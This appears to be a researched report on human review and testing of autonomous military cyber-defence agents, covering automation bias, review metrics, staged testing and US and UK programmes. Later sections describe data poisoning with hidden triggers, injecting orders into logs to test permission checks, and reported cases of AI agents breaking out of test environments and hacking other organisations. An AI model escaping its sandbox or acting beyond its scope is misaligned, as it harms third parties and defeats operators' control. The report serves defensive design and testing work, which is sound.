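The first difference is too large to be due to chance, but the second could be. Seeing the verdict therefore did far more harm when it was wrongly reassuring than when it was a false alarm. Some of this trust was reasonable, because Bono had told them that 95% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

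When there is time, analysts should check a sample of the alarms that the agent dismissed, without seeing its verdict, as Bono's control group did. An operator who sees only requests for countermeasures never sees these alarms. Bono concludes that analysts should not review emails the agent considers harmless, because they would mostly agree with it. That is too risky on a vehicle, where one missed intrusion could disable a weapon.

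Military training may reduce automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task with AI advice. When the task was easy and the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the public. The cadets were officers in training and were not defending a network, so the result does not show how a tired operator would judge an unfamiliar attack.

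Time pressure can make such mistakes worse without making them more frequent. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in tissue samples was above or below 25%, first on their own and then after seeing advice from an AI system. In 67 of 560 cases, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold, and in 38 of those their first answer had been right. Those 38 are about 7% of all cases, so the rate among cases with wrong advice must have been higher. Under time pressure, the experts still abandoned a right answer in about 7% of cases, but their estimates were further from the truth.

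A ranked list creates a similar problem called anchoring, in which the operator starts from the first option and adjusts too little from it. Evidence for this in cyber defence is indirect, since none of these experiments changed the order of a list of countermeasures. Engineers could easily test it by showing the same alarm to two groups of operators, with isolation listed first for one group and file restoration first for the other. If the two groups' choices differ much, the operators are relying on the order.

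When there is time, operators can record their own judgement before they see the agent's recommendation. The medical study shows that this does not eliminate wrong changes of mind, but it makes them visible because the record contains both judgements. When there isn't time, operators can instead answer a factual question, such as whether the crew needs the computer. This avoids anchoring because the question does not reveal which option the agent prefers.

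### Loss of skill and awareness

Operators can also lose skills over months of leaving the work to the agent. Researchers in aviation and process control described in the 1980s and 1990s how people who only monitor a machine get out of practice and lose track of its state, and then have to take over at the most difficult moments. Kott similarly compares the supervisor to a passenger who has not driven for years.

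Recent research offers less evidence on skill than on approval by habit. In Microsoft's trial, analysts with at most a year's experience found 8 to 9 percentage points more of the malicious emails than more experienced analysts did. Bono thinks this is because junior analysts deal with such emails every day. If so, recent practice matters more than seniority, and a unit should regularly have its operators handle incidents without the agent.

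Awareness conflicts with the wish to ask fewer questions. In the workshop report by Kott and colleagues, Benoit LeBlanc, Paul Losiewicz and Sylvain Hourlier propose treating the operator's attention as a limited resource. They borrow a model from aircraft cockpits, based on four ways in which people save mental effort:

- Routine. The agent carries out fixed reflexes that nobody has to confirm.
- Anticipation. The operator knows in advance what the agent will do by default, and prepares to override it if necessary.
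- Schemas. Agent and operator rehearse a procedure with fixed decision points, so they need few messages during the mission.
- Delegation. An agent that cannot deal with a problem reports this and passes it to another agent or a person.

These correspond to the workshop report's four levels of human involvement. The model would reduce the number of requests, since only decisions that need outside information have to wait for a person. But an operator can easily lose track of reflexes that the agent does not report. LeBlanc and his co-authors want operators to know all the reflexes beforehand, and accept that radio silence may still limit the operators' awareness. A list of reflexes shows only what the agent might have done, so the operator also needs to see what it did as soon as the agent can report it.

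The French company Thales had used the model in a cockpit demonstrator, but nobody had tried it with cyber-defence agents. LeBlanc, Losiewicz and Hourlier call it the most controversial part of their proposal, because it relies on an analogy between human and software thinking. They give no workload measure that would show whether an operator is overloaded.

Their advice on development is easier to accept. They recommend designing the interface and the agent together and testing prototypes long before operational trials, since people and agents adapt to each other in ways that are hard to simulate. The NATO group instead left human interaction until last in its later roadmap.

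### Prototypes with military users

The British ARCD programme came closer to following this advice. It commissioned Tulpa, which specialises in human-machine teaming, to build a console for managing cyber-defence agents at different levels of autonomy. Tulpa interviewed more than ten military stakeholders about what users would need. In simulated incidents, users could set the agent's policy, monitor its performance, correct its behaviour while it ran and review its actions afterwards. These functions go well beyond approving single actions and include the kind of goal-setting that Kott prefers.

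Frazer-Nash's *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025) says the programme evaluated its prototypes with military users to explore how different autonomy modes can build trust and encourage adoption. Neither this article nor the newsletter gives the number of users, their error rates or their decision times. The work shows that military users can be involved early, but it is not evidence that any autonomy mode improves decisions.

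Trust is also a doubtful goal by itself. Frazer-Nash's *Do you trust the AI yet?*, another publication from the programme, describes several layers of explanation as a way to build trust. In Microsoft's trial, however, analysts who saw the agent's wrong reassurances missed far more malicious emails than those who worked without the agent. A good console should make operators trust correct recommendations more than incorrect ones.

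The programme also included a "first aid" agent, built by Exalens for people without cyber training, such as most vehicle crews. The agent either contains an attack itself or recommends an action that a non-expert can understand, to gain time for a proper repair. The team installed it on an experimental military drone system, and early field trials showed that it could be integrated. The newsletter does not report whether non-experts make good decisions with it.

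### AI and human plans at Locked Shields

Review may work better when people have hours instead of seconds. In *Evaluation of AI Agent Accelerated Cyber Operations Planning*, Sarjakivi and Moilanen used Locked Shields 2025, a NATO exercise in which 17 teams defended a fictional country's networks. They gave the exercise scenario and orders to five AI agents of increasing complexity, each with three language models, and compared the resulting plans with the human teams' post-exercise reports. Three experts who had led national teams rated the AI plans.

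The best agent scored 7 out of 10 overall and 80% for whether its plan could be carried out. With OpenAI's GPT-5, it also got full marks for choosing which systems to defend first. All the other agents invented some of those systems or left some out. The most complex agent started with the best agent's answer and tried to improve it by simulating the enemy's response, but it focused on partly invented details and its answer no longer included the full list of systems.

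The agents were worst at staffing. Their teams were on average 85% smaller than the human ones. A smaller team is not necessarily a mistake, since the most successful human teams were 23% below the average size, but that difference is far too small to explain the gap. Over 93% of the AI plans had a flat organisation, whereas more than 81% of the human teams had several layers of command.

Sarjakivi and Moilanen conclude that AI can speed up planning but is not ready to run such operations alone. In their comparison, they ran each combination three times and kept the best answer, which favours the AI. The experts did not rate the human plans, so it is unknown whether those would have scored more than 7. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

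The experiment still shows that software and people are suited to catching different mistakes. A program can compare a plan with the list of real systems and find every invented one, so operators should not have to do this. Judging whether a team is large enough requires people who have run one. The same division would help with countermeasures, with software checking that the target exists and that the action breaks no hard limit, and the operator judging what the crew can do without.

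### Measuring whether the review works

Ordinary records cannot show how good a review is. In the security centre with the AI assistant, the only outright disagreements were seven cases that the assistant called malicious and the analysts called benign. Only one of these was a clear error by the assistant. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* takes this as a sign that the analysts remained vigilant. However, an error that an analyst overlooks looks like an agreement in the records, so the number of errors caught does not show how many were missed.

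The solution is to seed the requests, which means mixing in recommendations that the engineers know to be good or bad. Four measures then describe the review:

| Measure | How to calculate it | Limit in the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Bad recommendations rejected | Seeded bad recommendations refused, divided by all seeded bad ones | At least about 73% |
| Good recommendations refused | Seeded good recommendations refused, divided by all seeded good ones | At most 5% |
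| Answers in time | Answers within the review window, divided by all requests | As many as possible within the window |
| Workload | Requests per operator in the busiest hour | At most 10 |

The first two limits apply to a one-minute review of isolating the computer against an attacker who needs 30 minutes. If operators wrongly refuse 5% of good recommendations, they have to reject about 73% of bad ones for the review to be worthwhile. None of the civilian groups reached that rate with planted or excessive actions. Yan's participants rejected about 60% when they decided on every action, the people who tested Claude Code rejected 14%, and Microsoft's analysts rejected 46% of the planted false alarms. These results show that the requirement is demanding, but they don't predict how military operators would perform, because the tasks were different.

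The engineers need to measure both error rates, because an operator who refuses everything rejects every bad recommendation but also every good one. They also need enough tests. If an operator wrongly refuses 2 out of 20 good recommendations, the true rate could be from 1% to 32%, at the 95% confidence level. With 5 out of 100, the range is 2% to 11%, which is entirely below the 13% at which reviewing isolation is not worthwhile, however fast the review.

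Late decisions show that the operator has too much to do or that the request is too long. Very fast ones suggest that the operator didn't read the request, since even a 24-word question takes six seconds to read. Engineers should time each decision from when the request enters the queue and compare it with the time allowed for that request, instead of averaging the times.

Engineers should also count how often operators change their minds, separating changes from wrong to right from changes from right to wrong. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026), a study of how to explain alerts to security analysts, counts how often participants changed their initial judgement after reading an explanation. This count shows that the explanations had an effect, but not whether they helped. In the medical study, 29 changes were improvements and 38 were mistakes, so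 by that standard the AI advice did more harm than good.

If an operator approves a seeded bad recommendation, the system has to block the action before it reaches the equipment. Most seeding belongs in exercises, because tests during a fight would take up attention that the crew needs. Seeds should also be about as rare as real errors, because operators who know that half of the requests are tests will be much more suspicious than they would be on a mission.

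Some of the tests should come after dozens of routine requests, because the people who tested Claude Code did worst after 50 or more prompts. Others should take place at night and at the end of long shifts, when operators are likely to be tired. If operators fail, the unit can shorten the requests, reduce their number or add staff. If none of this works, the commander should no longer count human approval as a safeguard when deciding whether to permit that action.

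## Testing the agent and changing its autonomy

If operators let bad recommendations through, the safety of the mission depends on how often the agent makes them. Engineers therefore have to test the agent as well as the operators. The commander decides how much authority the agent has at first, and that authority should later be widened or narrowed according to the test results.

### Five stages of testing

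Tests should begin where a mistake costs nothing and move step by step towards the real network.

1. Simulation. The agent defends a software model of the network. Engineers can run thousands of attacks overnight, but the model contains only the behaviour that somebody programmed into it.
2. Emulated network. Real operating systems and programs run on virtual machines, so a restart takes as long as the software needs, and an overlooked dependency causes a real failure.
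3. Representative hardware. The agent runs on the same kinds of computers and radios as the vehicle has, under a realistic load.
4. Running alongside operators. The agent receives live data and records what it would do, but has no power to act.
5. Limited live authority. The agent may take a few reversible actions on a few computers while a person watches.

The fourth stage is the first with real users and real background traffic, so it gives the best estimate of the false alarm rate. But it provides no evidence about side effects, because the agent never changes anything, so engineers have to measure those in the second and third stages. They also shouldn't count every disagreement with an operator as the agent's mistake, since the operator may be wrong. Specialists need to establish afterwards what happened.

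### The British test process

QinetiQ, a British defence technology company, developed a six-phase process for testing cyber-defence agents as part of the ARCD research programme. According to the company's public summary, which does not name the phases, testers identify the main risks, estimate them, and update the estimates after each round of evaluation, while developers improve the agent between rounds.

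In the demonstration, three companies built the agents and trained them in a simulator called PrimAITE, and a fourth, QinetiQ, evaluated them independently. The best agent then moved to PalisAIDE, a more realistic environment. Both environments represented a military communications network with two types of attacker and a range of users. The testers scored an agent by how well those users could still achieve their objectives.

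QinetiQ compared the network's normal performance with its performance under attack, measured how well the agent restored it, and checked whether the agent did any harm when there was no attack. The last comparison is easy to forget and can decide whether the agent is worth having. Suppose that tests produce these (invented) rates of mission success:

| | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Without the agent | 95% | 40% |
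| With the agent | 90% | 80% |

The agent adds 40 percentage points during an attack and subtracts 5 when there is none. It therefore helps on balance only if more than one in nine missions is attacked. A test consisting entirely of attacks would have measured the gain but not the loss.

The move to PalisAIDE revealed gaps between simulation and the more realistic environment. QinetiQ attributes them to how the two were configured and concluded that more varied training could make agents more robust. It gives no scores, so the size of the gaps is unknown. Engineers can measure them by running the same attacks in both environments and comparing the results for each countermeasure. A gap could arise, for example, if an agent learned in simulation that every alarm arrives one step after the attack. On a real network, where alarms arrive late and out of order, it could then isolate the wrong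 computer.

QinetiQ says more work is needed before deployment, including standards for accepting an agent into service and better cooperation between agents and human operators.

### What the British demonstrators achieved

Most of the programme's published results come from simulators, and the agents' opponents were usually simple. In an early test against an attack that floods a service with traffic, a trained agent beat rules written with an experienced human defender in only about half of the cases, but it coped with a wrongly configured network, which the rules did not cover. In a simulation of a ship's propulsion and cooling systems, agents found winning strategies more than 95% of the time even when a quarter of the alerts never reached them.

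*Towards autonomous cyber-defence*, by Cheah, Stone and colleagues, describes a more demanding demonstration, which simulated a convoy in which only the lead vehicle has a driver. An insider at the base hijacks a module in the lead vehicle and sends false position messages, so the whole convoy leaves its route. The navigation module rejects any position too far from its current estimate, so once the false messages have shifted that estimate, it may reject the correct position even after the messages are blocked. One agent therefore has to block the false messages before another resets the navigation module.

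The agents managed this and recovered the convoy. Cheah and colleagues used a scripted attacker whose starting point, timing and location varied, rather than one that learns, because a learning attacker and the defenders might have specialised in beating each other. This was reasonable for training, but the result does not show how the agents would perform against a person who notices the block and tries something else.

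The project scored agents by mission outcome. A vehicle earned 5 points for arriving on time with its cargo, 4 for arriving late with it, 2 for arriving without it and 0 for not arriving. Delivering the cargo late therefore lost only one point. If the cargo is ammunition for a battle that starts at noon, an agent trained on these scores will stop the convoy far too readily.

Larger networks remained difficult. Outside one project, the largest network that the programme's trained agents had successfully defended by mid-2024 had about twenty computers, while an army's office network has many thousands. In that project, agents trained on a network of nine computers won 93.5% of the time on a different nine-computer network and, in preliminary results, 88.4% of the time on one with fifty.

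The "first aid" agent for non-experts was tested on the most realistic equipment. On a test rig with sensors, a small robot, servers and laptops, it faced a real attack and blocked the attacker's connections. The developers judged its responses suitable at three stages of the attack: planting a remote-control channel, scanning the network and guessing passwords. The test shows that the software can act on real machines, but three responses are far too few to estimate an error rate.

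### Checking the ranking against what happened

An agent can win most of its simulated battles and still rank countermeasures badly, for instance if a drastic action nearly always works. Engineers should therefore record every estimate before a test and compare it with the result.

Testers can check the agent's estimates of whether alarms are real by grouping the alarms by the probability it gave them. If it gave 40 alarms a 70% chance of being real and only 20 were, the true share is probably between 34% and 66%, so the agent was overconfident. Testers also need to check the agent's ranges for time to effect, which are too narrow if they should contain 90% of the results but contain only 60%.

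To test how well the agent predicts a countermeasure's operational impact and side effects, engineers should have it list beforehand which functions the crew will lose. They then carry out the countermeasure and check what stops working. If a function fails that was not on the list, this suggests an unknown dependency.

Small errors can add up. Suppose tests of the worked example produce the following averages, which are invented but all fall within the designer's original ranges.

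| Estimate | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of isolating the computer | 15 | 24 |
| Time to isolate it | 2 s | 4 s |
| Chance that isolation stops the attack | 0.9 | 0.85 |
| Time to restore the file | 20 s | 25 s |
| Chance that restoring stops the attack | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The expected loss from isolation rises from 29.1 to 43.3, and the expected loss from restoring the file falls from 42.9 to 40.7. Restoring the file is now the better choice, although none of these corrections alone would have changed the order.

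Engineers can also measure how often the top-ranked plan was the best one by trying every option on a replica, from the same starting point and against the same attack. In a live incident, they see the result of only one plan.

This measure is easy to misread because even a perfect ranking can score low. If every original estimate in the worked example is correct and the countermeasures fail independently of each other, isolation is always the right choice given the agent's information, but it is the best option in hindsight in only 34% of cases. Doing nothing is best in 33%, mostly because the alarm was false. Restoring the file is best in 30%, and a full shutdown in 3%. A perfect ranking would therefore score 34% here, and a score of 15% over many replays would mean that some estimate is wrong.

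The average loss is more informative. A defender who always knew the best option in advance would still lose about 13 units per alarm, compared with 29 for the agent. Better information could therefore reduce the agent's average loss by at most 16 units, and engineers can calculate how much of that reduction would come from each new sensor or question to the crew.

### False evidence

These checks rely on evidence that an enemy can manipulate. The enemy can trigger false alarms, for instance by planting a harmless file that resembles known malware, or route an attack through an ally's server so that the agent blocks the ally.

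In exercises, a friendly team should therefore have the second task of making the agent do as much damage as possible to its own side. Evaluators should record how many units of loss the team causes and how much access it needed. If someone with an ordinary user's account can make the agent isolate the computer that receives the crew's orders, the agent has created a new weakness.

Requiring evidence from a second sensor helps only if the enemy cannot deceive both sensors at once. With the detector from the worked example, one alarm means there is about a 70% chance that the attack is real. If two independent detectors of this kind both raise an alarm, the chance rises to 95%. If both read the same log file, the second adds no evidence and the chance stays at 70%. An agent that treats them as independent would calculate 95% from one forged log entry, which exceeds the 77% minimum for shutting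 everything down.

Tests also need to include unusual events that are not attacks. Cheah and colleagues point out that an emergency braking signal is always an anomaly but not always an attack, and that a defence which filters out engine control messages could itself be dangerous. An agent should be tested with many such signals on a test rig before anyone installs it in a moving vehicle.

### Poisoned training data

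An enemy can also tamper with the agent's training data, which is called poisoning. If recordings of an enemy tool are labelled as normal traffic, the agent may learn to ignore that tool. Labelling a friendly program as hostile could teach the agent to attack it. Brian Hermann is in charge of buying cyber systems at the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs many of the Pentagon's shared networks. In June 2026 he named poisoning and hijacking by adversaries among his main concerns, MeriTalk reports.

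Ordinary tests are poor at finding this kind of tampering. The agent may behave correctly until it encounters a file name that only the enemy knows. If that name never appears in the tests, an agent that has been tampered with can still complete 3,000 trials without an error.

Agents that learn from their own missions are especially exposed, because the enemy supplies part of the experience. Several precautions reduce the danger:

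- Record where each piece of training data came from, so that engineers can remove everything from a source that proves unreliable.
- Keep a set of test cases that no training process can change, and run every new version against it.
- Compare the new version's decisions with the old one's, and have a person look at each difference that involves a drastic action.
- Keep the old version ready to reinstall.

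Learning should stay switched off during a mission unless someone has tested the learning process itself against deliberate tampering.

### Agents that leave their assigned scope

Agents built on language models can do harm even when no enemy has deceived them. Several leading AI companies disclosed in 2026 that their agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations (DefenseScoop, *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs*, 2026). In one case, an OpenAI model attacked the machine-learning company Hugging Face. Wayne Sok, a product manager for the US Army's defensive cyber warfare programme, called this case a reality check because nobody had intended it.

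These incidents show that instructing an agent to stay within a test environment does not reliably keep it there, and that the environment itself may not contain it either. An instruction such as "never touch the brakes" is also unreliable, because the model may misunderstand it, stop following it during a long task, or reach its goal in a way the instruction does not cover. The incidents cannot be used to estimate a failure rate for cyber defence, because the agents were not defending military networks.

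Permissions should therefore depend on controls that the model cannot change. The model proposes a command, and a separate, much simpler program checks it against the commander's permissions before the command runs. That program also tracks the agent's running totals against the cumulative limits. The agent's account should have no rights on computers outside its scope, and the firewall should block connections the agent has no reason to make. The record of its actions should be kept on a system where the agent can add entries but not delete them.

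The checking program needs its own tests. Engineers can order the agent to break each rule, hide such an order in a log file that the agent will read, or replace the agent with a script that sends prohibited commands. The controls should block every prohibited action in these tests. If the agent attempts a prohibited action on its own initiative, the attempt counts as a failure even if the controls block it, because the agent may next try something they do not cover.

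### Army Cyber Command's agents

The US Army has begun to put agents on its live network, though almost everything known about them comes from officials' speeches and interviews. Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to build the agents. DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* (2026) reports that the task force had eight to ten people and produced working agents in about 45 days. By August, the command was using 17 teams of agents to search the Defense Department's network every day. Eubank, the head of the command, said it had avoided commercial frontier models, partly because of their cost.

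The task force trains each agent for a job that people also do, such as analysing a suspicious computer. TechRadar's *US Army gives AI agents cyber jobs* reports that an agent must qualify for its job before it receives missions. According to The Vanguard USA, agents first work in a sandbox and later on the Army's part of the network, where people check their work and retrain them after mistakes. This order resembles the stages described above.

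Standards meant for people are less reliable for judging agents. A person who passes an examination can usually handle somewhat different problems, but the British agents had trouble with networks unlike those in their training. Copies of an agent also share its faults. If one of 17 identical agents mistakes a harmless program for malware, the other 16 will probably do the same, whereas 17 people would be unlikely to all make that mistake.

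Ceder reports that a governance board within the command decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised. Eubank told a conference on 12 October that "all work right now is safeguarded with a human in the loop" (MeriTalk, 2026). He also said that every team of agents checks in with its human team daily. His remarks do not make clear whether people also approve each consequential action beforehand. If the daily check is the only one, it is not even supervision in the usual sense, because nobody could stop an action that lasts seconds. The answer may differ between tasks. An agent that only searches for intruders needs less control than one that disconnects computers.

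Officials have made other claims that outsiders cannot check:

- Eubank said that none of the agents had strayed so far.
- He also said that an agent did in two days what would take an analytics support officer six months.
- Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said that Panoptic Junction, the Army's AI monitoring platform, detects malicious activity about 90% of the time.

None of these claims came with a test method, a number of cases or an error rate. The third also gives no false-alarm rate. In the quiet camp of the worked example, a detector caught 90% of attacks, but eleven in every twelve alarms were false. British results are older and more modest, but the teams described their simulated attacks and networks, so others can judge the results' value.

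The command uses agents for attack as well as defence. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes documents on plans for autonomous agents that hack adversaries. Good results in defence would not justify using agents to attack, because the targets, the law and the possible harm to outsiders differ.

### From approved rules to automatic ones

The Defense Information Systems Agency has described a different path. Hermann would like to automate 75% to 80% of a defensive operator's daily work. At first, people would review and approve each response rule that an AI system writes. As operators gain confidence, new rules would take effect immediately. Hermann did not expect this to be perfect, and said the department was not yet ready to let AI make defensive decisions independently at scale.

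Approving a rule is a kind of pre-authorisation, since the rule may trigger thousands of times after one person has read it. This saves human attention but multiplies the effect of an error. When rules take effect immediately, without approval, no person has authorised the actions they trigger, unless someone has set limits on what any rule may do.

A safer intermediate step would be to test every proposed rule on the past month's records. If a rule would have blocked 3 known attacks and 400 harmless connections, a program can reject it without human review. Rules that pass could start on a few computers and expire after a day unless an operator renews them. The agency could then let the agent apply one more kind of rule at a time without approval, starting with the kinds that people almost never reject after careful review.

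### Project Griffin

Through Project Griffin, the Army is trying to buy agents that respond to attacks as well as detect them. The project is a pilot, so its published requirements describe what the Army wants but do not prove that any product can do it.

The planned system would receive alerts from the Army's sensors, separate real threats from false alarms, and order existing security tools to respond. Intelligence Community News' *Army seeks Project Griffin* lists isolating computers and blocking malicious traffic among the actions. DefenseScoop mentions seven kinds of command, from placing temporary firewall blocks to repairing vulnerabilities. Administrators must be able to set and check the confidence required for each level of response. The Army also wants a record of every action, an "undo" function, and a switch that stops pending higher-level autonomous actions within seconds.

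Because the agent would act through separate security tools, those tools could enforce its permissions from outside the model, but only if they reject commands beyond its authority. The stop switch and the undo function also need realistic tests. If the agent sends five commands a second and the switch takes ten seconds to work, 50 more commands go out after someone presses it. Undoing a command may also be slow, since removing a faulty software patch can take hours.

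The Army received more than 100 proposals, narrowed them to ten and planned to make two awards on 16 October. *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (Harper, 2026) identifies the winners, named later that month, as Amazon Web Services and the technology company World Wide Technology, and puts the pilot's combined value at $2.6 million. World Wide Technology is working with another company, Crogl, on the connections between agents and security tools, and somebody has to enforce permissions at each connection.

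Pugh described the goal as a response "within prescribed parameters of a human operator, or even in conjunction with that". The first half describes pre-authorisation and the second could mean approval, so the awards leave unclear how much freedom the agents will have. According to The Vanguard USA, the Army was still deciding in October which actions to allow. The Army also plans two further projects, one on deceiving attackers and one on automated testing of its own defences. Army engineers could use the testing project to test Griffin's agents, as long as the testing software does not share the agents' blind spots.

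### When to widen, narrow or withdraw authority

A commander should change the agent's authority separately for each action, type of target and environment. If the agent has successfully isolated office workstations 200 times, that is a good reason to let it isolate other office workstations, but not a reason to let it restart a vehicle's control computer.

| What the evidence shows | Decision |
|---|---|
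| Harmful errors are below the commander's limit at 95% confidence, estimates match results, deception tests found no serious weakness, and undoing the action works | Widen authority by one action or one group of computers |
| Errors are more frequent than expected, results often fall outside the predicted ranges, or the software, equipment or mission has changed | Narrow authority to the last level that the evidence still supports |
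| The agent attempts a prohibited action, someone may have tampered with it, records are missing, or the stop switch fails | Withdraw all live authority until investigators find the cause |

Narrowing the agent's autonomy should require less evidence than widening it. If a commander has accepted a failure rate of 1% and the agent fails 3 times in 100 live actions, the failures could be bad luck. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% would fail three or more times in 100 actions about 8% of the time, and four or more times about 2% of the time. Even so, making the agent ask for approval again until engineers have investigated the failures does little harm, unless attacks are fast and frequent.

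The people who decide how much autonomy an agent gets should not depend on its success. In the British demonstration, the evaluators and the developers came from different companies. Army Cyber Command's governance board belongs to the same command that builds and uses the agents, so an outside evaluator should at least check the evidence before the board lets an agent act unsupervised.

### How many error-free trials are enough

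If an agent has a failure rate p, its chance of completing n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the rate is below p, engineers need enough trials to make this chance 5% or less:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For small failure rates, this is roughly 3 divided by p. The last column gives the number of trials needed if one fails.

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Trials without a failure | Trials with one failure |
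|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

In the worked example, 30 trials could not rule out a 10% chance that isolating the computer crashes the navigation software, so the risk could be as high as 5 units. After 299 trials without a crash, the risk would be at most 0.5 units. But isolation already ranked first, so the extra trials would be better used to refine an estimate that could change the ranking.

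A 1% failure rate may also be worse than it sounds. If a fleet's agents isolate 200 computers a year, that rate means an average of two failures and an 87% chance of at least one.

The calculation is valid only if the trials resemble the mission and differ from each other. Running one simulated attack 299 times with the same settings provides little more evidence than running it once. Engineers must also fix the number of trials beforehand. An agent that fails exactly 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing the 299-trial test, but if engineers start again after every failed test, it has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten attempts. The count restarts after any update that could affect the agent's decisions.

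Live operation alone rarely provides enough cases. At ten relevant alarms a month, 299 trials would take two and a half years, and the software would have changed by then. Most trials must therefore run on replicas, with live results used to check whether the replicas are realistic.

Even testing on replicas is too slow to rule out the worst failures. If a commander would accept no more than one chance in a million that a countermeasure disables the brakes of a moving vehicle, the agent would need about three million trials without a failure. It is far easier to enforce the existing ban on such actions with a simple interlock that engineers can test completely.
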